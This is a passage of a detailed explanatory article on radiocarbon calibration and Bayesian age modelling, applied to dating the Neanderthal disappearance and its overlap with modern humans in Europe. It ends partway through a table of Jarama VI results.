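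Anything that grew in such air started with an F of 1.7 instead of 1. Allowing for this, and for the correct half-life, turns the age formula into:

calendar age = [radiocarbon age + 8033 × ln(1 + Δ14C/1000)] × 8223/8033

The charcoal from Castelcivita has a radiocarbon age of 36,120 years. If the tree grew in air with a Δ14C of 700‰, the correction adds about 4,260 years, and the half-life adjustment brings the calendar age to about 41,300 years. This is within the published range for the charcoal's layer, 41,910 to 40,570 years.

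The calculation requires the value of Δ14C when the tree was alive, which depends on the age being calculated. Researchers therefore use a calibration curve, which gives the radiocarbon age expected for each calendar age. A program compares the measured radiocarbon age with the whole curve and calculates how well each calendar age fits. The result is a range in calendar years before 1950 (cal BP), usually with a 68.3 or 95.4 per cent probability of containing the true age.

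### What the curve is made of

An international working group publishes IntCal, the standard curve for the northern hemisphere. The 2020 edition, IntCal20, replaced IntCal13 and extends back 55,000 years instead of 50,000. Every point on the curve requires material that scientists can date without radiocarbon and whose carbon came from the atmosphere by a route they understand.

| Material | How scientists find its calendar age | Problem with its carbon |
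| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree rings, back to about 14,000 years ago | Counting rings and matching overlapping trees | None: it comes straight from the air |
| Older "floating" tree-ring series | Rings give the intervals; other records give the position | None |
| Leaves and twigs from Lake Suigetsu, Japan | Counting yearly layers, with help from stalagmites | Comes from the air, but the measurements have larger errors |
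| Stalagmites | Uranium-thorium dating | Some comes from ancient limestone |
| Corals | Uranium-thorium dating | Seawater carbon is older than air, and fresh water can alter the coral |
| Shells of tiny sea creatures in mud | Matching climate swings to those in stalagmites | Seawater carbon is older than air |

Uranium-thorium dating works on stalagmites because uranium dissolves in water and thorium hardly does. A new layer therefore contains uranium but almost no thorium, and thorium then builds up at a known rate as the uranium decays. Stalagmites also contain old carbon from limestone, which makes their radiocarbon ages too old, but this can be corrected for if the share of old carbon stays fairly constant. Stalagmites from Hulu Cave in eastern China look about 480 radiocarbon years too old where they overlap with tree rings, and this offset varies little. In stalagmites from a flooded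 cave in the Bahamas, the offset is more than three times as large and much less steady, so they have less influence on the calibration curve.

The part of IntCal20 that covers the Neanderthal disappearance includes no coral data. The working group removed all corals older than 25,000 years because their values scattered widely, probably as a result of exposure to fresh water when sea level was lower.

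The other materials are less independent of each other than they may appear in the table. Muscheler, Adolphi and colleagues (2020), in *Testing and Improving the IntCal20 Calibration Curve with Independent Records*, explain that the calendar ages in the older part of the curve come largely from uranium-thorium dating. The marine sediments are dated by comparison with Hulu Cave, and the lake sediments are partly dated this way too. An error in the Hulu ages would therefore carry over into the other records, and agreement between the records would not reveal it.

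Volcanic eruptions can be used to check the calibration curve. At 95 per cent probability, IntCal20 converts the Campanian Ignimbrite's radiocarbon age of about 34,300 years to between 39,705 and 39,220 years ago, while argon dating gives 39,850 ± 140. The two ranges are five years apart, and their midpoints differ by about 390 years. Muscheler and colleagues suggest that the quoted errors are too small or that the curve is slightly off. Dates for two younger eruptions, in Japan and New Zealand, agree with the curve within their errors. The correction of more than 5,000 years is therefore about right, but it could still be off by a few centuries, which matters when estimating the length of an overlap.

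### The magnetic field and the Laschamp excursion

The Earth's magnetic field deflects many cosmic rays away from the atmosphere. When the field weakens, more of them get through and produce more carbon-14. About 41,000 years ago, in what geologists call the Laschamp excursion, the field weakened drastically and its poles reversed for less than a thousand years. *A Global Environmental Crisis 42,000 Years Ago* (Cooper, Turney and colleagues, 2021) reports that the field fell to as little as 6 per cent of its present strength while the poles were changing places, and was at about a quarter of its present strength while they were reversed.

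Carbon-14 started to rise well before the magnetic poles reversed. Bard, Heaton and colleagues (2020), in *Extended dilation of the radiocarbon time scale between 40,000 and 48,000 y*, describe a low level until about 48,000 years ago, then an increase of more than 500‰ within a few millennia. The level reached about 700‰ some 41,000 years ago. Cosmic rays also produce beryllium-10, and the amount reaching Greenland's ice peaked at about the same time, which is separate evidence that more cosmic rays were arriving.

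A high level of carbon-14 in the air makes a date too young, but the gap between two dates stretches only if the level is changing. Suppose two animals died a thousand years apart. The earlier animal has lost an extra 11.5 per cent of its carbon-14 through decay. If the level in the air rose by 13 per cent between the two deaths, the earlier animal also started with 11.5 per cent less. The laboratory cannot distinguish the two deficits, so it attributes both to decay and calculates a gap of about 1,950 radiocarbon years.

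When carbon-14 in the air falls, radiocarbon ages end up closer together than the true ages. If it dropped by 11.5 per cent over a thousand years, an animal that died at the start of that period and one that died at the end would have the same radiocarbon age. Archaeologists call such a stretch a plateau, and radiocarbon alone cannot put events within it in order.

Bard and colleagues calculated the number of radiocarbon years per calendar year across IntCal20. This ratio is below 1 for most of the past 55,000 years. Between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago it peaks at between 1.5 and 2, depending on whether they average over longer or shorter stretches of the curve. The peak is centred on about 43,000 years ago, when carbon-14 was rising, rather than on the Laschamp excursion itself.

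### What Hulu Cave and the kauri logs added

IntCal13 was weak over this stretch because its record from Hulu Cave reached back only about 27,000 years, and the older part depended on other materials. IntCal20 added two more stalagmites from the cave, which extended the record to almost 54,000 years ago.

Kauri are large conifers from northern New Zealand, and their trunks can survive in swamps for tens of thousands of years. IntCal20 includes a kauri tree-ring series from Mangawhai that is almost 1,500 years long. Carbon-14 stays fairly steady for about 500 years of the series, then rises by about 200‰ over the next 800. The rings establish how long the series is but not when it began.

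Muscheler and colleagues discuss two ways to date the start of the rise in carbon-14. Matching it to beryllium-10 in Greenland ice gives a date of about 42,500 years ago, while matching it to other radiocarbon records gives one about a thousand years earlier. The new Hulu measurements agree with the earlier date. Errors in counting the ice layers can explain only about 250 years of the difference, give or take 250. Muscheler and colleagues think a change in the carbon cycle most likely explains the rest. If the oceans absorbed less carbon-14, more of it would have stayed in the air, but the ice would hold no trace of this because beryllium does not circulate in the same way. The magnetic field therefore accounts for much of the increase in carbon-14, but probably not for its exact timing or size.

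The new data in IntCal20 can make calibrated dates between about 34,000 and 42,000 years ago up to 700 years older than with IntCal13, and those between 42,000 and 50,000 years ago more than 1,000 years younger. An interval that starts before 42,000 years ago and ends after it therefore shrinks at both ends.

### From Bacho Kiro to Saint-Césaire

Bard and colleagues illustrated the effect with the oldest modern human in their selection, from Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria, and the youngest Neanderthal, from Saint-Césaire in western France. The Bacho Kiro bone has a radiocarbon age of 42,450 ± 510. The Neanderthal's is 6,250 years less, or 36,200, with an error of about 750. (Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 910 for the difference.)

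| Scale | Time between the two individuals |
| --- | --- |
| Radiocarbon years | 6,250 ± 910 |
| Calendar years, IntCal13 | 5,000 ± 860 |
| Calendar years, IntCal20 | 3,960 ± 710 |

Changes in atmospheric radiocarbon produced more than 2,000 years of the apparent overlap. Replacing the IntCal13 calibration curve with IntCal20 accounts for about 1,000 of them. Bard and colleagues describe the total effect as a compression of about 60 per cent, meaning that the radiocarbon gap is about 60 per cent longer than the calendar gap. Calibration therefore removes a little over a third of the radiocarbon gap. Every estimate of the overlap made before 2020 used an older curve and needs recalculating.

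Calibration moves the dates of these individuals further apart but keeps them in the same order, because older samples have older radiocarbon ages on the IntCal20 curve, at least over spans of many centuries.

The stretching also makes individual dates more precise. If there are two radiocarbon years to each calendar year, an error of 200 radiocarbon years covers only about 100 calendar years, plus the curve's own uncertainty. For a Neanderthal from Les Cottés in France, the error falls from 270 radiocarbon years to 250 calendar years with IntCal13 and 160 with IntCal20. Two layers that formed 500 years apart are easier to distinguish in this period than in most others, because their radiocarbon ages may differ by almost a thousand years.

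Calibration cannot add information that the measurements lack. The gap between Bacho Kiro and Saint-Césaire is 6.9 times its error in radiocarbon years but 5.6 times its error after calibration with IntCal20, because calibration shrinks the gap by a slightly larger proportion than the error.

The figure of 3,960 years is also a poor guide to how long the two populations could have been in contact. The two caves are about 2,000 kilometres apart, and Bard and colleagues caution that contact has to be judged region by region, from sites close to each other. Choosing the oldest and youngest dates from a set also tends to exaggerate the gap, because measurement error often contributes to extreme dates.

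Contamination could matter as much as the choice of curve. If 0.3 per cent of the carbon in the Saint-Césaire sample were modern, its true radiocarbon age would be about 38,700 years, and the gap would fall from 6,250 to about 3,700 radiocarbon years, even before calibration. There is no particular evidence that the sample is this contaminated, but it is hard to rule out. Bard and colleagues say that the shape of the new curve makes thorough cleaning more important.

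### A more detailed curve can give wider dates

IntCal20 is smoother than the real history of atmospheric radiocarbon. Around 42,000 years ago it has only one measurement every 120 to 250 years, each with an error of 250 to 350 years, so it can miss short swings. The working group built the curve by averaging many possible histories that fit the measurements. This averaging flattens any swing that appears in every history but at slightly different dates, even though the data contain it. Muscheler and colleagues recommend using the separate histories instead of the average when fitting a closely spaced sequence of dates.

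Another kauri log, from Ngāwhā, came too late for IntCal20. Cooper and colleagues measured carbon-14 at 40-year intervals through 1,700 years of its growth and used the Hulu record to place it in time. They found a steep rise starting 42,350 years ago and a peak of 782‰ at 41,800, about three centuries before the magnetic field fully reversed. The difference between 700 and 782‰ changes a calibrated age by nearly 400 years. (Cooper and colleagues also argue that the weak field changed the climate and contributed to extinctions, but the tree's value for calibration does not depend on that.)

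Talamo and colleagues inserted the kauri measurements into the part of IntCal20 covering 43,977 to 41,116 years ago and recalibrated the human bones from Bacho Kiro. Several ranges became wider. For one bone, with a radiocarbon age of 41,850 ± 480, the range at 68.3 per cent probability grew from 690 to 1,100 years. The kauri data add small reversals and plateaus to the curve, so one radiocarbon age can fit several separate calendar dates. The narrower range was partly a result of IntCal20's smoothness. This qualifies the gain in precision that Bard and colleagues described, and it means that even the order of events a century or two apart can be uncertain.

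### Several occupations in one layer at Bacho Kiro

Talamo and colleagues used the more detailed curve to re-examine a layer at Bacho Kiro that contains modern human bones. The layer is only 5 to 8 centimetres thick but has more than 20 precise radiocarbon dates, which a team that included Talamo published in 2020. That team had modelled the layer as one continuous phase lasting about 600 years, but Talamo and colleagues later concluded that this forced the dates too close together. The model had shifted the youngest human bone, dated to 39,750 ± 380 radiocarbon years, towards an older age that fitted its measurement badly. The program's agreement score for the bone was 12.7 per cent, well below the usual minimum of 60.

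The dates were divided into groups averaging about 41,600, 40,600 and 39,300 radiocarbon years. One model was built with all three groups and another without the youngest.

| Treatment of the dates | Start and end of occupation (years ago, 68.3% ranges) | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated separately, no model | 45,440 to 42,700 | 2,740 years |
| One phase, as in 2020 | 44,670 to 44,070 | 600 years |
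| Two phases, youngest group left out | 44,630 to 43,860 | 770 years |
| Three phases | 44,490 to 42,780 | 1,710 years |

In the three-phase model, two of the four dated humans lived between 44,650 and 44,400 years ago. A third lived at least 190 years later, and the fourth at least 310 years after that. If this model is right, people used the cave several times, and so little sediment built up in between that the excavators saw a single layer.

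There is good evidence that the layer covers a long time. The oldest and youngest human bones differ in age by 2,700 ± 640 radiocarbon years, which is more than four times the error. Unless one of the dates is wrong, these people lived centuries apart.

The evidence for separate occupations is weaker. Talamo and colleagues report statistical tests showing that the three groups differ in age, but they formed the groups by sorting the dates by age, so the tests were almost certain to find a difference. The youngest date in the oldest group (41,080 ± 260) and the oldest in the middle group (40,790 ± 250) agree within their errors. A rapid rise in atmospheric carbon-14 could also spread a short period over many radiocarbon years, leaving a gap in the radiocarbon ages of a continuously occupied site.

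The youngest group is also doubtful. Three of its four dates were not in the 2020 model, and the fourth comes from a person whose mitochondrial DNA is among the oldest modern human lineages, which fits poorly with such a late date. But four similar dates are harder to dismiss than one. Talamo and colleagues consider both models possible, and the two place the end of the occupation about 1,100 years apart.

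Climate evidence has not settled the matter. Oxygen isotopes in 13 animal teeth, 12 of them from this layer, suggest people lived there in a cold period, whereas the 2020 model placed them mostly in the preceding warm one. The new models put some of the people in the cold period but leave the largest group of dates in the warm one. Comparisons with the Greenland climate record also require care, because Cooper and colleagues found that its ages for this period are about 265 years younger than those from Hulu Cave. That difference is as long as some of the gaps the three-phase model is supposed to reveal.

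### Tree rings from the last ice age

More trees from the ice age would show which details of the calibration curve are real. In *Breaking the Limits*, Talamo, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) call for a much more detailed curve between 50,000 and 15,000 years ago. As an example of the detail possible, they cite buried larches from Revine in north-eastern Italy, which have carbon-14 measurements less than ten years apart. TerraDaily reported that the Revine chronology uses 33 trees and that carbon-14 varied more between 18,475 and 17,350 years ago than IntCal20 indicates.

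The larches are more than 20,000 years too young to change any Neanderthal date. But they strengthen the case that IntCal20 has smoothed over real swings in atmospheric radiocarbon in other parts of the ice age, as the kauri logs had already shown for the centuries around 42,000 years ago. The kauri section that Talamo and colleagues used in 2023 begins just under 44,000 years ago, so it barely changed the main calibrated range of the oldest Bacho Kiro bone, about 45,400 to 44,600 years ago. That range may widen too when someone finds trees old enough to test it.

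## Bayesian models and the end date of about 40,000 years ago

A calibrated date gives the age of one bone or piece of charcoal, usually to within several centuries at best. No single sample can date the disappearance of a population, so researchers estimate it by combining dates from many layers and caves in a Bayesian age model. The model also uses information that a laboratory cannot measure, such as the order in which the layers formed. The estimate of about 40,000 years ago comes from a model of this kind that the Oxford project published in 2014.

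### What the order of layers adds

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising existing knowledge in the light of new measurements. Bronk Ramsey (2009), in *Bayesian Analysis of Radiocarbon Dates*, writes it for chronology as:

p(t | y) ∝ p(y | t) × p(t)

Here t is a set of possible dates for all the events at a site, and y is the set of radiocarbon measurements. The prior, p(t), is the probability of those dates before taking the measurements into account. The likelihood, p(y | t), is how well the dates fit the measurements and the calibration curve. Multiplying the two gives, up to a constant, the probability of the dates given all the evidence. The prior includes the order of the layers, so any set of dates that makes a lower layer younger than the one above it has a prior of zero.

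Suppose a cave has two layers. A bone from the lower layer dates to 42,000 ± 600 years ago and a bone from the upper layer to 42,300 ± 600. The lower bone should be older, so the dates are in the wrong order, though they agree within their errors. For simplicity, this example treats the dates as calendar ages with bell-shaped errors. One way to apply the constraint is to draw a pair of ages at random from the two measured ranges, many times, and discard every pair in which the lower bone is younger. About 36 per cent of the pairs remain, and the model's date for each bone is its average age in those pairs.

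| Layer | Measured age | Age after requiring the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 42,300 ± 600 | 41,860 ± 480 |
| Lower | 42,000 ± 600 | 42,440 ± 480 |

Each date has moved by about 440 years and become more precise without any new measurements. All the extra information comes from the excavators' reading of the layers, so if that reading is wrong, the new dates are worse than the old ones.

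The model gives dates in the right order even when the measurements contradict the order of the layers. If the lower bone had been dated to 40,000 ± 600 and the upper one to 43,000 ± 600, only about 2 pairs in 10,000 would survive, and their averages would be roughly 41,600 and 41,400, each about 1,600 years from the laboratory's measurement. It is much more likely that one of the measurements is wrong or that a burrowing animal moved one of the bones.

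A real model may contain dozens of dates, with too many possible combinations to work through one by one. Programs such as OxCal, which Bronk Ramsey wrote, instead generate a large sample of possible histories in which the more probable ones appear more often. Researchers publish the range that contains 95.4 per cent of the sampled dates for an event.

### Phases and boundaries

A phase is a group of events that belong together, such as the deaths of all the animals that people butchered in one cave during the period when they made Mousterian tools. Its start and end boundaries are usually not dated directly, so the model estimates them from the dates in between.

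A group of dates needs its own prior, because treating each event as independent and equally likely to fall at any time favours long spans. Bronk Ramsey shows that, under this assumption, the prior for the total span of n events is proportional to the span raised to the power n − 2. With 20 events, a span of 2,000 years starts out 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times as probable as a span of 1,000 years. The usual remedy is the uniform phase model, in which events are equally likely to fall anywhere between two boundaries but cannot fall outside them. Each event then has a prior of 1 divided by the length of the phase, which cancels the bias towards long spans.

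Measurement error scatters radiocarbon dates, which can make a site seem to have been occupied for longer than it was. Historic England's *Bayesian Chronological Modelling* demonstrates this with simulated dates for two invented sites, one used for 200 years and the other for only 40. Judging the calibrated dates by eye, most archaeologists would conclude that people had used both sites for several hundred years. A Bayesian model that assumes only that each group of dates comes from one site can show that the second site was used for a much shorter time.

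The same scatter can create an apparent overlap between two populations that never met. Imagine 20 Neanderthals who all died just as 20 modern humans arrived, with an error of 500 years on every date. On average, the youngest Neanderthal date would be about 930 years too young and the oldest modern human date about 930 years too old, giving an apparent overlap of nearly 1,900 years. Talamo and colleagues similarly argue that most dates in the real record have such low resolution that they could suggest an overlap of about 2,000 years across different regions.

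An end boundary also allows for the time after the last dated event. If nine animals died at random moments during a 5,000-year occupation, the last of them would on average have died 500 years before it ended. The model makes this allowance automatically, but it assumes that events occurred at a steady rate and then stopped.

### Dates that do not fit

Some of the dates in any large model are wrong. *Dealing with Outliers and Offsets in Radiocarbon Dating* (Bronk Ramsey, 2009) gives four reasons. The laboratory may have mismeasured the sample. The sample, such as a bone, may be contaminated with carbon from another source. A whole set of measurements may be biased relative to the calibration curve. Finally, the measurement may be right but the object unrelated to the event being dated, for example because it has moved between layers. Bronk Ramsey thinks this last problem is probably the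 most common.

One approach is to find and remove bad dates. OxCal gives every date an agreement index, which drops when the model has to place the date in an unlikely part of its measured range. If the index is below 60, a researcher should consider rejecting the date. The youngest human bone at Bacho Kiro fell far below this in the one-phase model. But about 1 date in 20 will fall below 60 by chance. Historic England advises keeping these dates, because removing them biases the result. It advises excluding dates that are inaccurate for a technical reason or come from an object that slipped down from a later layer.

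The other approach keeps every date but gives the doubtful ones less weight. The researcher gives each date a prior probability of being wrong, typically 5 per cent. The program then compares how well the two possibilities, that the date is right and that it is off by some unknown amount, fit everything else. In the setting that Bronk Ramsey recommends for most purposes, the typical size of the error can be anything from 1 to 10,000 years. Bronk Ramsey demonstrated the method on 11 dates, all supposedly of the same age, for a single context at Tell Qasile in Israel. The probability of being wrong rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent for two of the dates and to 62 per cent for a third, and fell to between 2 and 4 per cent for the three that fitted best. The researcher can apply a separate rule to charcoal, which treats every date as too old, usually by a small amount, because the wood was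 already dead or old when it burned.

*The discovery of an in situ Neanderthal remain* describes how researchers used a model of this type to indirectly date a Neanderthal tooth from Bawa Yawan, a rockshelter in the Zagros mountains of Iran. They gave each radiocarbon date a 5 per cent chance of being out of place and required the layers to be in order. The model put the change from one layer to the next at 42,000 to 40,500 years ago, and the researchers estimated the tooth's age from its depth among the dated samples. The model's overall agreement index of 107 is a pass, but no better than a pass at 70, because the index also depends on how strongly the model constrains the dates.

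These checks compare the dates with one another and with the layers, so they cannot detect an error that most of the dates share. This is a serious limitation for dating the Neanderthal disappearance, because contamination nearly always makes dates too young. If most of the bones in a layer contain a little modern carbon, their dates will agree, and the date from the one clean bone will look like the outlier.

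### The 40 sites of the Oxford project

*The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Higham, Douka and colleagues, 2014) reports 196 radiocarbon measurements from 40 sites. The researchers concentrated on the last Mousterian layers in each region and also dated some of the later Châtelperronian and Uluzzian layers.

| Region | Sites | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain and Gibraltar | 17 | Gorham's Cave, Abric Romaní, L'Arbreda |
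| France | 10 | Arcy-sur-Cure, Saint-Césaire, Les Cottés |
| Italy | 5 | Fumane, Mochi/Bombrini, Castelcivita, Cavallo |
| Britain | 2 | Hyaena Den, Pin Hole |
| Belgium | 2 | Spy, Walou |
| Germany | 1 | Geissenklösterle |
| Greece | 1 | Lakonis |
| Lebanon | 1 | Ksar Akil |
| Russia (northern Caucasus) | 1 | Mezmaiskaya |

Of the 40 sites, which stretch from Spain to Russia, 27 are in Iberia or France. Lakonis, in southern Greece, is the only one in Europe between Italy and the Caucasus. The team did not date the Szeletian or the Bohunician, two industries of central and eastern Europe that archaeologists also class as transitional. Nor did it date the late Mousterian that others have reported near the Arctic. The results therefore cover western Europe much better than the rest of the continent.

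The samples were bone, charcoal and shell. The team ultrafiltered the bone collagen, which made up about 1 to 14.9 per cent of the bones' weight, and treated the charcoal with acid-base oxidation and stepped combustion. For the shell, they used density to separate the original material from mineral that had recrystallised in the ground. These were the best routine treatments of the time, but Oxford had not yet begun to redate the Neanderthals of Vindija and Spy using a single amino acid.

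Higham and colleagues modelled the dates in two stages. They first built a model for each site in OxCal from the calibrated dates and the order of the layers, and took from it the end boundary of the last Mousterian phase. This gave about 20 end boundaries, because some sites contributed none and the team combined eight sites in north-western Spain. They then put these boundaries into a second model, which treated each one as a single event in one long phase, the period when the Mousterian was ending across Europe. The end boundary of that phase is their estimate for the last Mousterian anywhere in the study area. It falls between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago at 95.4 per cent probability, or between 40,800 and 40,000 at 68.2 per cent.

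Neanderthals may have outlived the Mousterian if they also made the Châtelperronian, which always lies above it where a site has both. Higham and colleagues therefore ran the model again with the end of the Châtelperronian included. The result was practically the same, 40,890 to 39,220 years ago, because the Châtelperronian ended at about the same time as the Mousterian. The dispute over who made the Châtelperronian thus makes almost no difference to the end date.

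Chris Stringer, an anthropologist at the Natural History Museum in London, told The Scientist in *When the Neanderthals Disappeared* that the new dates seemed to have "falsified" the idea that Neanderthals had survived even later than 30,000 years ago. The rejection of such late survival is the most secure part of the result. For the old chronology to be right, the end date would have to be wrong by ten thousand years, and the known sources of error are much smaller.

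### A staggered end

Higham and colleagues describe the Mousterian as ending at "a very similar time" from the Black Sea to the Atlantic, but they also report significant differences between regions. Both descriptions are fair, because the end was spread over several thousand years, a short time compared with the more than 300,000 years that Neanderthals had lived in Europe.

The clearest contrast is within northern Italy. At Fumane, near Verona, the Uluzzian replaced the Mousterian between 44,800 and 43,950 years ago. At Mochi and Bombrini, neighbouring sites on the French border a little over 300 kilometres away, the Mousterian lasted until some time between 41,460 and 40,500 years ago. The gap between these ranges is 2,490 years, and their midpoints are about 3,400 years apart. No transitional industry followed at Mochi and Bombrini, which were unoccupied for a while before makers of the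 Aurignacian arrived.

The Mousterian ended considerably later at Abric Romaní and L'Arbreda, in north-eastern Spain, than at Fumane. It ended much earlier farther west, in Cantabria, on Spain's Atlantic coast. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* reports a later model for that region, which combined dates from previous studies with 46 new dates on ultrafiltered bone from 13 sites, all from bones that people had worked or butchered. According to the model, the Mousterian had disappeared from Cantabria by 47,900 to 45,100 years ago, before it ended at Fumane. The staggered pattern therefore does not depend on Italy alone, or on one set of measurements.

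The Châtelperronian began at some sites, including Arcy-sur-Cure in central France, before the Mousterian ended at Abric Romaní and at Geissenklösterle in Germany. If Neanderthals made both industries, groups in different parts of Europe were making quite different tools at the same time. If modern humans instead made the Châtelperronian, they reached France while Neanderthals were still living elsewhere.

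Higham and colleagues mapped the three industries at thousand-year intervals from 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. They also looked for caves where Mousterian layers alternate with layers of a transitional industry, which would suggest that the two populations had taken turns there, but they found little or no reliable evidence of such alternation. To explain this, they propose that the populations occupied separate areas and that modern humans spread in steps, first with the Uluzzian and a few millennia later with the Aurignacian.

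### How the overlap came to 2,600 to 5,400 years

To measure the overlap, the team took the start of the Uluzzian at Grotta del Cavallo, about 45,000 to 43,000 years ago, as the date modern humans arrived in western Europe. They then subtracted the modelled date of the Neanderthals' disappearance, 40,890 to 39,220 years ago, which gave an overlap of between 2,600 and 5,400 years at 95.4 per cent probability.

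Subtracting the ends of the two ranges would give an overlap of 2,110 to 5,780 years, but each of those figures requires both dates to lie at the extremes of their ranges, which is improbable. The program instead subtracts one date from the other within each of the many histories it has sampled. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The midpoints of the two ranges are about 3,900 years apart, and their half-widths, 1,000 and 835 years, combine as the square root of the sum of their squares to about 1,300. This gives an overlap of 3,900 ± 1,300 years, or 2,600 to 5,200.

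The estimated overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years depends on modern humans having made the Uluzzian at Cavallo, an attribution that rests on two milk teeth. If Neanderthals made it, the Cavallo date does not show when modern humans arrived, and the estimate has no basis. A new estimate would have to start from another site and could be shorter or longer.

By contrast, who made the Châtelperronian hardly affects the length of the overlap. Higham and colleagues noticed that it began at about the same time as the Uluzzian and suggested two explanations. Neanderthals may have copied newly arrived neighbours, or modern humans may have made both industries. In the second case, the Neanderthals' end date is that of the Mousterian, which is earlier than the Châtelperronian's by 140 years at the older end of the range and 40 years at the younger end. Modern humans would also have occupied a much larger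 part of Europe during the overlap.

The range of 2,600 to 5,400 years also applies to Europe as a whole, since it runs from the arrival of modern humans in the heel of Italy to the disappearance of the last Neanderthals anywhere on the continent. This was certainly long enough for the two groups to exchange ideas and perhaps genes, and the team called it "ample time". But the range does not show that any Neanderthals had modern humans living nearby for that long. Later work on southern Italy suggests that the Neanderthals there disappeared before any other group replaced them.

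### What could move the end date

The models used the IntCal13 calibration curve. With IntCal20, the date of the Saint-Césaire Neanderthal moves from 41,550–40,110 to 41,860–40,690 years ago, at about 68 per cent probability. The gap that Bard and colleagues calculated between this individual and the modern human from Bacho Kiro shrinks by about 1,000 years. A similar change would reduce the centre of the 2014 overlap estimate from about 4,000 years to about 3,000 and make the Neanderthal end date a few centuries earlier. The difference between Fumane and the sites on the French border would also shrink, though probably not disappear. These adjustments are rough because the boundaries depend on many dates, and proper ranges would require rerunning the models.

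Contamination could also mean that the true end date was earlier. The 2014 study gave Spy Cave an end boundary of 41,210 to 37,830 years ago, one of the youngest in the set. Devièse and colleagues later replaced it with a Belgian estimate about 3,000 years older, based on hydroxyproline dates. (The old range for Spy is also hard to reconcile with the statement by Higham and colleagues that every site's end boundary fell before 40,000 years ago.) An end boundary is especially sensitive to contamination because the latest few sites largely determine it and the latest dates are the most likely to be contaminated. However, other sites were also late. The Mousterian at Mochi and Bombrini, for example, ended only slightly before the date for Europe as a whole.

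Other weaknesses in the model could mean that the true end was later than estimated. The second-stage model assumes that the Mousterian ended at one site after another at a steady rate until none were left. But Tom Higham suggested in the University of Oxford announcement that Neanderthals may have survived "in dwindling populations in pockets of Europe". A dwindling population leaves small, rare sites over a long period, and excavators could easily miss them. Bronk Ramsey describes models that let events tail off gradually and says they may suit some cases better than the uniform phase. If the Mousterian tailed off in this way, the last Neanderthals could have lived well after the end boundary at sites that no one has dated.

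The model also dates the end of a toolmaking tradition, and the last Neanderthal could have died later, perhaps after taking up a different industry. Adding the Châtelperronian accounts for the most obvious such industry, but if Neanderthals in central Europe were making Szeletian tools at the end, neither version of the model would include them.

Researchers can test how much such choices matter by changing one part of a model and running it again, which is called a sensitivity analysis. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* did this using IntCal20. It ran every model that contained dates on sea shells with and without the shells, because nobody knows how much older the carbon in local seawater was than the carbon in the air at the time. It also left out layers whose industry was in doubt and checked the Bayesian results against two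 other statistical methods. Agreement between the methods would increase confidence in the statistics, but it could not rule out contamination, because all the methods use the same dates.

Southern Iberia is the largest gap in the 2014 result. The project took samples from Gorham's Cave, Zafarraya and other southern sites, but none supplied an end boundary for the overall model. Higham told The Scientist that the team had found no evidence of late Neanderthals in Iberia, where specimens once thought to be 32,000 years old turned out to be more than 50,000. The published study is more cautious, saying that the late dates reported earlier could not be reproduced, that it is unclear how long Neanderthals persisted in the south, and that only more dating can show whether they lasted longer there than elsewhere.

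## Claims that Neanderthals survived later in southern Iberia and the far north

Some archaeologists argue that Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia for about three thousand years longer than elsewhere in Europe. The Oxford project could not settle how long they lasted there. Most of the dates once cited for late survival were wrong, but a few are harder to dismiss. A similar claim about northern Russia is based entirely on the style of some stone tools.

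### Gorham's Cave and the Ebro frontier

The latest dates proposed for Neanderthal survival come from Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar. In 2006 Clive Finlayson and colleagues reported radiocarbon dates from a trench at the back of the cave and concluded that Neanderthals had lived there until 32,000 to 28,000 calendar years ago. Even João Zilhão, the leading advocate of late survival in Iberia, rejects these dates. In *The late persistence of the Middle Palaeolithic and Neandertals in Iberia* (2021), he points out that they do not follow the order of the layers and that some samples are of doubtful origin or chemistry.

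Another objection is demographic. *Pego do Diabo (Loures, Portugal)*, a study of a cave near Lisbon, argues that an isolated hunter-gatherer population needs at least several hundred people to keep reproducing, and therefore a very large territory. Modern humans were living along the Iberian coast by about 36,000 years ago, so a remnant Neanderthal population around Gibraltar would have had to last for thousands of years without that much territory.

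A hearth in the middle of the cave is better evidence for a less extreme claim. In the 1990s, excavators found in the hearth a burnt pine cone scale that dates to between 37,700 and 35,600 years ago. But the only shaped tool found with the hearth is a notched piece of quartzite, so it is uncertain who lit the fire.

Zilhão first argued some thirty years ago that Neanderthals survived later south of the river Ebro, which crosses north-eastern Spain, than north of it. North of the river, the Mousterian is followed by the Châtelperronian, then the Protoaurignacian and then the Early Aurignacian. In 150 years of research, nobody has found a Châtelperronian point or the split-based bone point typical of the Early Aurignacian south of the Ebro region. The first secure sign of modern humans there is the Evolved Aurignacian, a later phase that began about 37,500 years ago. Zilhão thinks it unlikely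 that such a large and well-populated part of Europe stood empty in the meantime, and concludes that Neanderthals were still living there and making Mousterian tools.

When Zilhão first proposed this "Ebro frontier", the available dates meant it could have lasted as long as ten thousand years. In the current version, it lasts about four thousand years, beginning some time after 42,000 years ago and ending between 37,400 and 37,000 years ago.

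The proposed barrier includes the Pyrenees and the mountains south of the Ebro, because the river alone would not have stopped anyone for that long. Between them lay near-desert in cold periods and dense mountain forest in warm ones. Zilhão cites a later case in which the same region seems to have divided groups of modern humans. Archaeologists have found a distinctive stone point, used by hunters about 22,000 to 20,000 years ago, across the 800 kilometres from Valencia to Portugal, but not in Catalonia, only 200 kilometres north of the easternmost find. This makes a long-lasting frontier plausible, but to show that Neanderthals lived south of one, archaeologists need Mousterian sites that reliably date to between 42,000 and 37,000 years ago.

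### Redating the southern sites

Wood, Barroso-Ruiz and colleagues (2013), in *Radiocarbon dating casts doubt on the late chronology*, set out to test whether late Neanderthal sites existed. According to Science News' *Earlier Neandertal demise suggested by redating*, the team collected 215 animal bones from 11 sites. After ultrafiltration, the bones from nine sites had too little organic matter left to date. The usable samples, reportedly eight, came from Jarama VI, a rock shelter in central Spain, and Zafarraya, a cave in the mountains of Málaga with Neanderthal fossils.

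Both sites had been important to the case for late survival, and both turned out to be much older than their earlier dates. The Oxford results for three butchered bones from Jarama VI, which the database IntChron lists, are:

| Sample | Carbon-14 left (% of modern level) | Radiocarbon age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JA-6 | 0.008 ± 0.093 | older than 50,200 |
| JA-18 | 0.096 ± 0.097 | older than 47,000 |
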